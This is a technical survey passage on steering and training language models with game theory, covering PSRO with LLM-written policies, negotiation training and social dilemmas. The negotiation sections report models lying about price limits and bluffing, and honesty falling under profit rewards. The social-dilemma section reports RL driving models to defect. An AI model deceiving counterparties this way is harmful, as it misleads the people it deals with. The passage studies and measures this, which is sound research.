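In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) kept the model's weights fixed and used instructions to the model as strategies. In a fruit-trading game, the instruction set the tone of a message, such as "assertive" or "submissive". In a debate, the instruction specified whether to argue from logic, character or emotion, and in a scheduling game it specified a day to propose. A model from Google's PaLM 2 family wrote the messages, and another language model judged the payoffs.

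A solver calculated which instruction from a fixed list to use at each turn. The table gives averages over 200 generated games. The middle column shows how much a player would gain by adopting the solver's choices when neither player had guidance. The last column, NashConv, shows how much players would gain by abandoning the solver's choices when both were following them.

| Game | Gain from adopting | Gain from abandoning |
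|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Players could therefore gain about four times as much by adopting the guidance as by leaving it. The last column covers only switches to other instructions on the list, so it gives little information about an opponent who writes freely.

PSRO can extend the list of instructions. To find a best response, the program samples new instructions, tests each one against the current equilibrium and keeps the one with the highest payoff. In fruit trading, the list started as "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", with most weight on "submissive". Three rounds added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

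Gemp and colleagues note that building the game tree takes many calls to a language model, and that the model judging the payoffs makes mistakes. The generated messages also have to follow the solver's guidance. In debate, a separate model recognized the intended style in 75 of 100 messages. Training doesn't change the language model, so without the solver it plays as before. To avoid running the solver each time, they trained a small network to predict its choices. When players could pick between this version and the unguided model, at equilibrium they picked this version about 76% of the time in fruit trading but only 44% in scheduling.

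### New policies as programs

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a language model write each new policy as a Python program. A program can play thousands of games without calling the model again, so filling in the payoff table takes little compute. People can also read the program to see how it plays.

In their method, CSRO, each round begins with a payoff table and an equilibrium mixture, as in PSRO. The program then prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with the rules, the interface for playing the game and the opponents in the mixture, either as source code or as a summary in words. The model writes a program meant to beat that mixture. Hennes and colleagues compared three oracles:

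- ZeroShot accepts the first program the model writes.
- LinearRefinement tests the program against the mixture. If it loses on average, the model gets the score and tries again, up to ten times or until the program at least breaks even.
- AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps modifying several groups of programs in parallel and the best scorers are more likely to be modified again.

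An earlier system, LLM-PSRO (2025), also used programs but only picked the best of several attempts, without giving the model feedback.

The first test was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 throws. Playing at random is unexploitable but wins nothing from weak opponents, so a good player has to find patterns in its opponent's moves without becoming predictable itself. Hennes and colleagues ran 20 rounds of CSRO and played the final mixture against 43 programs from past competitions. In the table, the average score is wins minus losses per 1,000 throws, and the worst loss is the result against whichever of the 43 programs did the most damage. The last column is the average score minus the worst loss.

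| Agent | Average score | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement with code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement with summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Contextual regret minimization | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
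| Gemma 3 27B, predicting each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, predicting each throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

CSRO easily beat a version of PSRO whose networks were trained by reinforcement learning, but that baseline did much worse than random play, so the comparison is not very informative. Contextual regret minimization, an older method that also learns by self-play, beat the best CSRO variant in all three columns. Hennes and colleagues took its results from a 2023 study. The two agents that use a language model to predict each throw also had a higher difference than the best CSRO variant, but they call the model 1,000 times per game.

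Hennes and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the most effective oracle for low exploitability. Its worst loss was 12.5 points smaller than that of LinearRefinement with code, but its results varied by ±20.3 across five runs, so the evidence is weak. The worst loss is also only a lower bound on exploitability, because none of the 43 programs was written to beat CSRO.

The best single program, produced by LinearRefinement, averaged 238.3, which would place it between second and third in the competition. It runs 32 different predictors of the opponent's next throw and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another has 32 times the influence. The program also guesses how the opponent is predicting it and plays to beat the move it expects.

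### Overfitting to one opponent

The prompt can't always hold the source code of every opponent, so Hennes and colleagues tried two ways to choose which opponents to include. One included every policy above a minimum weight in the mixture, and the other included the five with the most weight. The top five generally gave better results. Hennes and colleagues suggest this is because the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest policy, as it did in round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example. A model given only this opponent writes a program that beats it but does badly against others.

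Leaving out the opponents altogether was worse. ZeroShot still averaged 135.3 points, but its worst loss was 614.2. Giving it the opponents' code instead of summaries also hurt. The difference was −54.3 with code and 63.5 with summaries, although the result with code varied widely between runs. Hennes and colleagues think responding to many programs in a single attempt is harder than responding to a short description.

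The model's pretraining data probably includes programs written for rock-paper-scissors competitions. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model has likely seen strategies for the game, but argue that it still had to respond to a particular mixture of new programs.

### Results in poker

The other test was 100 hands of Leduc poker. Only three opponents were available: one that always calls, one that always folds when it can, and an equilibrium strategy for a single hand, computed with the CFR+ algorithm. The results below are averages over three runs, in the same format as before.

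| Agent | Average score | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 | 44.9 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement | 43.8 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot | 40.4 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 | −45.0 |
| CFR+ equilibrium | 39.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |

A stronger oracle gave better results in every column. AlphaEvolve's mixture also averaged more than the CFR+ equilibrium strategy, but only because of one very weak opponent, the player who always calls. It won 110.3 from that player, compared with 62.1 for CFR+. Against the player who always folds, it won less than CFR+, 42.0 to 57.4.

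The best poker program estimates how often the opponent folds and uses that estimate to calculate the expected value of a raise. It stops bluffing and raises only with strong hands if the opponent never folds, and it bluffs constantly if the opponent always folds.

Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method works in games with far more information to track, such as Stratego or StarCraft. Such a program also can't hold a conversation, so the method does not directly apply to negotiation or hidden-role games.

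### Co-evolving heuristics and problems

The two sides of the game can also be a problem solver and a problem setter. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, applied the PSRO procedure to programs for packing and routing. A language model writes heuristics, which are quick rules for finding good solutions, and also writes generators that produce problem instances. If $V(s,x)$ is the cost of heuristic $s$ on instance $x$ and $v^*(x)$ is a reference cost, such as that of the best known solution, the payoff is the average gap

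$$U(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[\frac{V(s,x) - v^*(x)}{v^*(x)}\right]$$

The heuristic is chosen to minimize the gap and the generator $g$ to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum. ASRO keeps a population of each, solves the payoff table for a mixture over each population, and then searches for a program that does best against each mixture. It runs for eight rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model. Some training instances always come from an ordinary generator, which keeps the heuristics from specializing too early.

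The comparison method, EoH, uses the same search but a fixed source of instances. The table shows average gaps in percent on standard test sets, where lower is better.

| Test set | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, same distribution as EoH's training | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Bin packing, hard instances in random order | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Bin packing, hard instances from small to large | 40.02 | 12.45 |
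| Travelling salesman, up to 200 cities | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Travelling salesman, 501 to 1,000 cities | 3.40 | 1.43 |
| Travelling salesman, over 1,000 cities | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Vehicle routing, X instances | 25.71 | 13.65 |

In one bin-packing run, a generator learned to send items that seem easy to pack at first but leave awkward gaps later. The next heuristic countered this by avoiding tight early fits that would leave unusable space. Ke and colleagues write that ASRO's advantage on the travelling salesman problem grows with the number of cities, but the advantage was smaller above 1,000 cities than between 501 and 1,000.

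They also tested self-play without a memory, in which the latest heuristic and the latest generator train only against each other. This did better than EoH but worse than ASRO, especially on larger routing problems. Training on a richer fixed mix of instances had the same result. Since all the methods used the same search, the comparison is good evidence that keeping old opponents and weighting them with a solver helps, at least when the policies are programs. ASRO also had a smaller gap than EoH when both were given the same running time.

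### Evolving the solver's own code

A language model can rewrite step 3 of the procedure, the code that turns a payoff table into a mixture. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did this with AlphaEvolve in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly modified the code, and the search favoured versions whose final mixture was less exploitable on four small training games. Li and colleagues then tested the result on 14 other games. They used exact best responses and exact payoffs, so the methods differed only in their solver.

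The search produced an algorithm called SHOR-PSRO. It blends the result of a form of regret matching, which plays policies in proportion to their accumulated regret, with a strategy that favours the single best policy. A schedule changes the blend during the run, and the algorithm uses different rules for training and evaluation. When Li and colleagues removed the regret matching, exploitability on the test games was about 18 times higher. Removing the schedule or the blending with the best policy made the results slightly worse on the training games and slightly better on the test games.

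They then wrote a simpler solver, PM-PSRO, by hand. Ordinary regret matching compares a policy's payoff with that of the current mixture, while PM-PSRO compares it with the plain average over the population. If three policies earn 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.2 and their differences from it are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. The solver adds up these differences over many steps and gives no weight to policies whose total is negative. On a typical test game, PM-PSRO's exploitability was about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's. Both had the lowest exploitability of all the methods on 12 of the 18 games.

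The same search, applied to counterfactual regret minimization, gives clearer evidence of overfitting. A simplified version of the evolved algorithm was about six times as exploitable as the full version on the training games, but 24% less exploitable on the other games. Much of the evolved algorithm's complexity therefore helped only on the games used to select it.

Li and colleagues warn that these results come from one evolutionary run, that people had to decide which parts to keep, and that the algorithms have no convergence proof. The games had fewer than 350,000 decision situations. Nobody has shown that the evolved solvers keep their advantage when a language model supplies noisy payoffs and imperfect best responses.

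### More players, or payoffs that do not cancel

The table grows quickly with more players. If each of three players has 20 policies, the table has 20³ = 8,000 entries, and playing 400 games per entry takes 3.2 million games. Solving the table also gets harder, because a computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum table in polynomial time, but no efficient method is known for general tables.

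More importantly, the equilibria are no longer interchangeable, so it matters which one the solver returns. Lanctot and colleagues warn that new policies can overfit to the equilibrium the solver chose.

In the stag hunt described earlier, for example, suppose the population contains only a policy that hunts hare. The best response is to hunt hare too, so double oracle stops in the first round and never adds a policy that hunts stag, even though both players would earn 4 instead of 3 by hunting stag. If the population contains only a policy that hunts stag, double oracle also stops in the first round. With both policies in the population, the table has three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or both hunt stag 75% of the time. Which one is used depends on the solver's rule for choosing among equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a population that starts with a cooperator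 adds a defector in the first round, and the new equilibrium is for both to defect.

A coarse correlated equilibrium avoids some of these difficulties. In such an equilibrium, a shared random signal picks everyone's policies together, and no player gains by committing to another policy in advance. When every player uses a regret-minimizing solver, the record of their joint play approaches an equilibrium of this kind. Players may do worse if they draw separately from their own parts of the mixture, because the equilibrium depends on the shared signal. Gemp and colleagues used this kind of solution for fruit trading, where both sides can gain from a deal, and also tried a solution based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. Their low NashConv values in that game mean that the guidance was stable, but not that it led to good deals.

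Training against a population can still help outside zero-sum games. Lanctot and colleagues ran a cross-play test with small networks that played laser tag in a grid world. Naive learners scored 34% less with partners from other training runs than with their own on the smallest map, and 72% less on one of the larger maps. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO scored 5.5% and 15% less. On the larger map, they averaged 15.9 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.7 for the naive learners. In two other tasks that needed little coordination, the naive learners scored almost as well with new partners as with their own. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites extensions of the method to team games and non-zero-sum games, but the tests described above in which language models wrote policies as programs used only two-player zero-sum games.

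## Training negotiators

Bargaining over a price is a mixed-motive game because both sides gain from a deal, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates this with a bag of rice. The seller will accept no less than $1 and the buyer will pay no more than $2, because those are the prices they can each get on the open market. The $1 difference is the surplus, the total the two gain by trading with each other.

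The Nash bargaining solution is the price that maximizes the product of the two gains. Here it is $1.50, which gives each side $0.50 and a product of 0.25. At $1.90 the seller gains $0.90 and the buyer $0.10, so the product drops to 0.09. The higher price changes only how the $1.00 total is split. But if the two fail to agree in 20% of negotiations, the expected total gain falls to $0.80, whatever price they settle on in the rest. Training can therefore go wrong in two separate ways, by producing lopsided deals or by making agreement less likely.

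Rewarding a negotiator only for its own side's profit can lead to more failed deals and a worse outcome for the other side. If an item costs the seller $1 and is worth $2 to the buyer, a seller that always settles at $1.50 earns $0.50. A seller that holds out for $1.90 and loses 20% of its deals earns $0.72 on average, while the buyer's expected gain falls from $0.50 to $0.08. Holding out stays more profitable for the seller until about 44% of deals fail.

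### Written feedback and fine-tuning

Early methods did not change the model's weights. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), two language models bargained, and between games a third, the critic, wrote advice that went into one player's prompt for the next game. Only the stronger models improved, and the improvement lasted only as long as the advice stayed in the prompt.

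Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, fine-tuned the model instead. It played Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a set of items that each values differently. After each round of self-play, Liao and colleagues kept the best games and trained the model to imitate them, separately for cooperative and competitive objectives. Although the trained models had learned by playing copies of themselves, they also did better than untrained ones with human partners and against human opponents.

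The 2026 studies use reinforcement learning with profit as the reward, so the model also learns from bad negotiations.

### How untrained models bargain

Miceli-Barone and colleagues first tested five untrained models at bargaining over ten cheap goods, such as rice, bread and soap. Each model played both buyer and seller. The players bargained for up to six rounds, and in each round both submitted a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

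The seller's limit is drawn from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half. For the rice, these halves are $1.20 to $2.10 and $2.10 to $3.00. A price of $2.10 is therefore always acceptable to both sides, even if neither knows the other's exact limit, so any failure to reach a deal is due to poor bargaining.

In the four conditions, both players knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An uninformed player still knew the range that the other's limit came from. In theory, a player who knows both limits should take most of the surplus from one who does not. The table shows the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's, so 0 is an even split and a negative number means the buyer got more.

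| Model | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

With all five models, the uninformed player got the better price. If the seller's limit were $1 and the buyer's $2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would settle at about $1.29 when only the seller was informed and about $1.68 when only the buyer was. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this happens because the uninformed player opens with an extreme offer and the informed one concedes towards it. The models closed at least 97.5% of deals in every condition.

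A language model, GPT-5.2, then rated the players' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means lying outright about one's own limit, 1 means making a misleading claim, 2 means withholding information without misleading, and 4 means being helpful even against one's own interest. A credulity score of 0 means distrusting everything the other player claims, and 4 means trusting it completely. When only one player was informed, its average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26, and the uninformed player's average credulity was between 2.25 and 2.69. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 claimed that it could not go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that price.

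### Training one side for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its own share of the surplus, with a reward of 0 for a failed deal. The model bargained without writing out its reasoning first. They used GRPO and a variant called CISPO, which clips updates differently so that every token keeps contributing to the gradient. Each group was 16 negotiations over the same item with the same limits. They replaced the 16 rewards with ranks from 1 to 16 before computing the advantages, so that one extreme deal could not dominate an update.

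The first experiments trained only one side. The trained side had access to both limits, and the other side did not. The table shows the changes from the untrained model in that condition. Prices and gains are fractions of the surplus, so in the rice example they can be read as dollars.

| Trained side | Method | Price | Trained side's gain | Trained side's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.454 | +0.341 | −0.345 |
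| Buyer | CISPO | −0.459 | +0.374 | −0.356 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.345 | +0.313 | −0.438 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.472 | +0.184 | −0.716 |

Each trained side got a better price and received lower honesty scores. The sellers' deal rate also fell, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. Every deal in this game realizes the whole surplus, so the total gain fell by the same amounts. The CISPO seller still earned more than before, which is the same trade-off as in the $1.90 example.

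The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. It had previously averaged 63% of the surplus, and it could have walked away and bought on the open market. Part of the seller's success therefore came from the buyer accepting deals it should have refused.

Training also affected trust. The untrained buyer's credulity was 0.455 higher against the GRPO-trained seller than against the untrained one, while the trained sellers became more suspicious. When neither side was informed, the trained buyers became slightly more trusting, by 0.11 with GRPO, and this effect recurred in about ten training runs.

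When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers on the raw rewards instead of ranks, the honesty loss was 0.301 with GRPO and 0.175 with CISPO. Rewarding profit alone is therefore enough to lower the scores, but how much depends on details of the training.

### Training both sides together

In the self-play version, one LoRA adapter plays both buyer and seller, and each negotiation uses one of the four information conditions at random. One might expect the price to settle near the midpoint, since both sides improve together. Instead, the trained seller gained two to three times as much in price against an untrained opponent as the trained buyer did. When the trained model played itself, the price changed as follows:

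| Method | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.074 | +0.012 | +0.188 | +0.153 |
| CISPO | +0.056 | −0.040 | +0.215 | +0.225 |

The price moved in the seller's favour except when only the seller was informed. In the rice example, CISPO raised the price by about 22 cents when only the buyer was informed. The seller's average gain rose by only 15 cents because the two sides closed fewer deals. The buyer's average gain fell by 22 cents, so the total gain dropped from $0.90 to $0.83.

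The main text of the paper gives a loss in total gain of up to 0.14 for self-play, but according to the appendix, that figure is for a trained seller playing an untrained buyer. The appendix gives a loss of 0.08 for self-play when neither side was informed, so self-play still left the pair worse off than two untrained copies.

When neither side was informed, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, and the buyer's credulity rose by about 0.15 with both. The buyer's greater trust may help explain why the seller came out ahead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call the outcome an equilibrium, but they tested the trained model only against itself and the untrained model. They did not train an opponent to check whether either side could still gain by changing its play.

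### What the honesty scores measure

All the honesty results depend on ratings by GPT-5.2, which is also one of the five models tested. Miceli-Barone and colleagues do not compare these ratings with human ones. The changes are also small on a five-point scale. A fall of 0.24 would result if 24% of the negotiations dropped by one point and the rest stayed the same.

The ratings may reflect the offers as well as the words. In one negotiation over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. The untrained seller offered "a fair price" and asked for $5.50, and the judge gave it 2 for honesty. The seller from the CISPO self-play run wrote an almost identical message but asked for $7.00, and the judge gave it 0. That seller then sold the salt at $6.50, above the buyer's limit. A high opening demand is not necessarily a lie, so part of the measured loss of honesty could come from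 tougher offers.

Training the buyer with CISPO also lowered the untrained seller's honesty score by about 0.1 in two conditions. The seller may have made more misleading claims to a tougher buyer, or the buyer's behaviour may have affected how the judge rated the seller.

### Training against a fixed opponent

Three other studies from 2026 trained one side against models that do not learn. They score failed deals differently, which helps explain why the results differ.

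Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters using GRPO. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the program blocked any deal below the seller's limit. The goods and prices came from Amazon listings. When the two agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was

$$R = \frac{\text{buyer's limit} - \text{price}}{|\text{buyer's limit} - \text{seller's limit}|}$$

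If the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, the buyer earns a reward of 0.9 by paying $1.10 and 0.1 by paying $1.90. Walking away earns 0. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, any deal earns a negative reward, so walking away is best. If the buyer offers more than its limit, the negotiation ends and the buyer loses one point.

The buyer went through four phases in 60 training iterations. Its opening offers first fell sharply. Between iterations 12 and 20 they were so low that the seller often refused to deal, and the reward stopped rising. Because a failed deal earned nothing, the buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and deals recovered. From iteration 30 it lowered them again, but it bargained for longer and still closed about 90% of deals.

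On products outside the training set, the trained buyer closed 92.0% of deals and took 84% of the surplus in those deals, up from 73.4% and 24% before training. The best untrained buyer, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, closed 91.8% and took 44%. When the seller was GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not trained against, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.408, more than twice that of a GPT-5.4 buyer. But it closed only 75.0% of deals, compared with 91.4% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

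The buyer still bargained effectively against sellers with hostile or pleading personalities. Against a seller that begged for a higher price, the buyer earned an average of 0.695, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues present this as robustness to manipulation, but it also means that the buyer pressed its advantage against a seller that claimed to be desperate.

### When reinforcement learning teaches a model to settle

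In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), players took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. In about 35% of the scenarios, the lowest price the seller would accept was above the highest the buyer would pay, so the right outcome was no deal.

They first ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five untrained models. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its limit, far higher than the others, and then conceded the fastest. It took 77.0% of the surplus and still reached a deal in 95.6% of the negotiations where one was possible, so aggressive openings don't always prevent deals.

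They then trained versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most cases, but they usually closed fewer deals. When the larger model was the seller against GPT-4.1, the deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. The models were then trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1, which raised that deal rate to 99.0%, but the seller's share fell back to 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had before any training.

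Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, whose profit component is the trained player's share of the surplus. This component is 0 both when the player walks away and when it accepts a losing deal. Only a deal can earn more than 0, so training pushes the model towards making one.

The larger seller also earned more by settling, because it closed more deals. After imitation, it closed 49.3% of deals and its share was no higher than 68% at any price level, so it earned at most 0.34 of the surplus on average. After GRPO, it closed 99% of deals with an average share of 40.2%, earning about 0.40 of the surplus.

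The reward caused a clearer failure when no good deal existed. Suppose the seller's limit is $2 and the buyer's is $1. Selling at $1 loses the seller a dollar, but the profit component of its reward is 0, the same as for walking away. Against o3-mini, the smaller seller accepted losing deals in 4.00% of such scenarios before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.50% after GRPO. The larger seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Liu and colleagues' buyer, which lost a full point for bidding over its limit, did so 10.35% of the time before training and 0.10% after. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison supports Bergemann and colleagues' proposal to add an explicit penalty.

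### Larger gains for larger sellers

Bergemann and colleagues had only two model sizes, so they could not say how the benefit of training depends on size. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sellers from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters. The buyer and seller negotiate a contract with 7 to 10 terms. Their interests are opposed on some terms, but on others each side has its own preferences and priorities, so both can gain by giving way on what matters less to them. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers and were tested against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

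The seller's reward runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and a failed negotiation carries a penalty of 0.3, so even the worst contract is better than no deal. With the same learning rate for all sizes, training raised the average score by 0.001 for the smallest model and by 0.023, 0.063 and 0.078 for the three larger ones, in order of size. Tripling the learning rate gave the two smallest models gains of 0.037 and 0.089, so their small gains at the original rate were partly due to that setting. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smallest models have a different architecture from the others, so the results do not isolate the effect of size.

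At the lower rate, the two larger sellers gained mostly at the buyer's expense. On deals that both versions closed, the buyer lost 88% and 93% as much as the seller gained, and the total gain hardly changed. At the higher rate, the buyer lost only about half as much as the seller gained, and the total rose by 0.035 and 0.042. Rewarding only one side's profit can therefore lead to better deals overall, if the contract allows them.

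One version of the smallest seller, trained at ten times the original rate, learned to exploit its training buyers. It scored 0.112 higher than the untrained model against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as those buyers, but 0.012 lower against Claude Sonnet 5. It closed 87.6% of deals, down from 93.9%. Its average score over both buyers was still higher than the untrained model's, but a test with only GPT buyers would have made it look much stronger than it was.

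### Does training for profit teach bluffing?

Only one of the four studies, by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, measured honesty. They found that the models already bluffed before training and that training for profit lowered their honesty scores further. One of the transcripts from Liu and colleagues also contains a clear bluff. The trained buyer, which had a budget of $56, opened at $10, raised its offer to $30 and told the seller "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The untrained buyer had opened at $50 for the same product and then offered its whole budget. The other two studies, by Bergemann and colleagues and by Tabacof and Joglekar, do not report on honesty or bluffing.

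The studies agree more closely that training leads to bolder offers. Liu and colleagues' buyer opened lower, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained sellers demanded more. Tabacof and Joglekar's larger sellers also learned to set out favourable terms in their first message. At the higher learning rate, the largest did so in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0%. Bergemann and colleagues' models are the exception, since GRPO made them settle for less than they had after imitation.

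Profit rewards allow bluffing because they depend only on the price. The players in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments also do not remember earlier negotiations, so a false claim about a limit does not hurt a player later. In Trust-and-Split, by contrast, a lie about a hand is revealed before the next round.

It is less clear whether the bluffs themselves increase profit. Among the untrained models, the informed players made misleading claims and still got the worse price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that these claims were not credible enough to move the price. In the salt example, training barely changed the messages, and the extra profit came from demanding more. Comparing the untrained models doesn't answer the question either, because each played against itself. The two sides' shares always add up to the whole surplus, so every model averages about half of it, however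 honest it is.

### Training against deception

Developers can also include honesty in the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, studied four kinds of dialogue, including one in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. In conversations with ordinary, harmless goals, eight language models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns. Models trained with human feedback, which is the usual way to make models safe, averaged 43%.

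Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by belief misalignment, the gap between the truth and what the listener believes after each message. A separate language model estimates these beliefs. Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller's hints raise this to 90%, the error grows from 0.5 to 0.9, even if no sentence was false. An earlier measure, deceptive regret, only measures how much the listener's beliefs change, so it gives the same score to a seller who lowers the buyer's estimate to 10%, which is closer to the truth. Of the measures the researchers tested, belief misalignment agreed best with human judgments of deception.

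They then fine-tuned a model with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, using a reward that penalizes deception. It was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. The comparison did not include negotiators trained for profit, so it does not show how much honesty the penalty would preserve when a bluff could earn more money.

None of the four bargaining studies added such a penalty, although both limits are available in the simulations and could be used to calculate one. In the bread negotiation, the buyer had only a range for the seller's limit, $1.20 to $2.35, so its best guess was about $1.78, $0.46 above the true limit of $1.32. If it believed the claim that the seller could not go below $2.30, its error would grow to $0.98. If the seller said nothing about its limit, the error would stay at $0.46, so penalizing only increases in the error would discourage the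 lie without forcing the seller to reveal its limit.

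## Defection in social dilemmas and the training methods that reduce it

In bargaining, a greedy player loses some deals, which limits how greedy it becomes in training. A single round of a social dilemma has no such limit, because the selfish action always earns more immediately and any loss comes later, from how the other player responds. Piche and colleagues trained language models with GRPO on three repeated two-player dilemmas, rewarding each copy only for its own payoff. In all three games, models from every family they tried ended up playing greedily, including models that had started out fairly cooperative.

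### The three games

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma repeated for ten rounds. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about this game, so Piche and colleagues removed its name from the prompt and called the actions A and B.

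In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both can see all the values. Both propose how many of each item to take. If the proposals $p_a$ and $p_b$ add up to more than the quantity available, $q$, the program shares the items in proportion:

$$q_a = \frac{q\, p_a}{\max(q,\; p_a + p_b)}$$

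Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls. Each hat is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, each book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and each ball is worth 1 to both. If each takes the items they value more and they split the balls evenly, both earn 105. If both ask for everything, each gets half of the hats, books and balls and earns 60.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, applies the same rule to ten coins. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. If both ask for all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 and 5 points. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the other earns 100. Asking for everything therefore earns the player with the losing hand 5 points and lowers the other player's score by 50. Hands vary from round to round, so two cooperators average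 50 points each per round, and two greedy players average 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started with rewards above the level of greedy play and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing to greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

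### Why the update favours defection

Suppose both copies cooperate with probability $q$ in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whatever happened before. Cooperating earns $3q$ on average, and defecting earns $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$. Subtracting the average reward gives the advantages

$$A(\text{cooperate}) = -(1 - q^2), \qquad A(\text{defect}) = q(1+q)$$

Cooperating has a negative advantage whenever the model's probability of cooperating, $q$, is below 1. At $q = 0.9$, the advantage is −0.19 for cooperating and +1.71 for defecting, so even a model that cooperates 90% of the time learns to defect more.

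Retaliation can reverse this. Suppose the other copy is less likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation, by an amount $s$. Defecting gains $1 + q$ now. In the next round, a player earns $4 - q$ more when the other copy cooperates, so a defection costs $\gamma s (4 - q)$ on average, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If the learner's own later moves stay the same, cooperation pays only when

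$$s > \frac{1+q}{\gamma(4-q)}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discount used for this game, $s$ must exceed 0.68. A copy that cooperates 90% of the time overall would have to cooperate about 97% of the time after cooperation and at most 29% of the time after a defection. A friendly model that usually forgives defection falls well below this threshold. Training then makes cooperation less likely after both kinds of round, so the difference between the two probabilities also tends to shrink.

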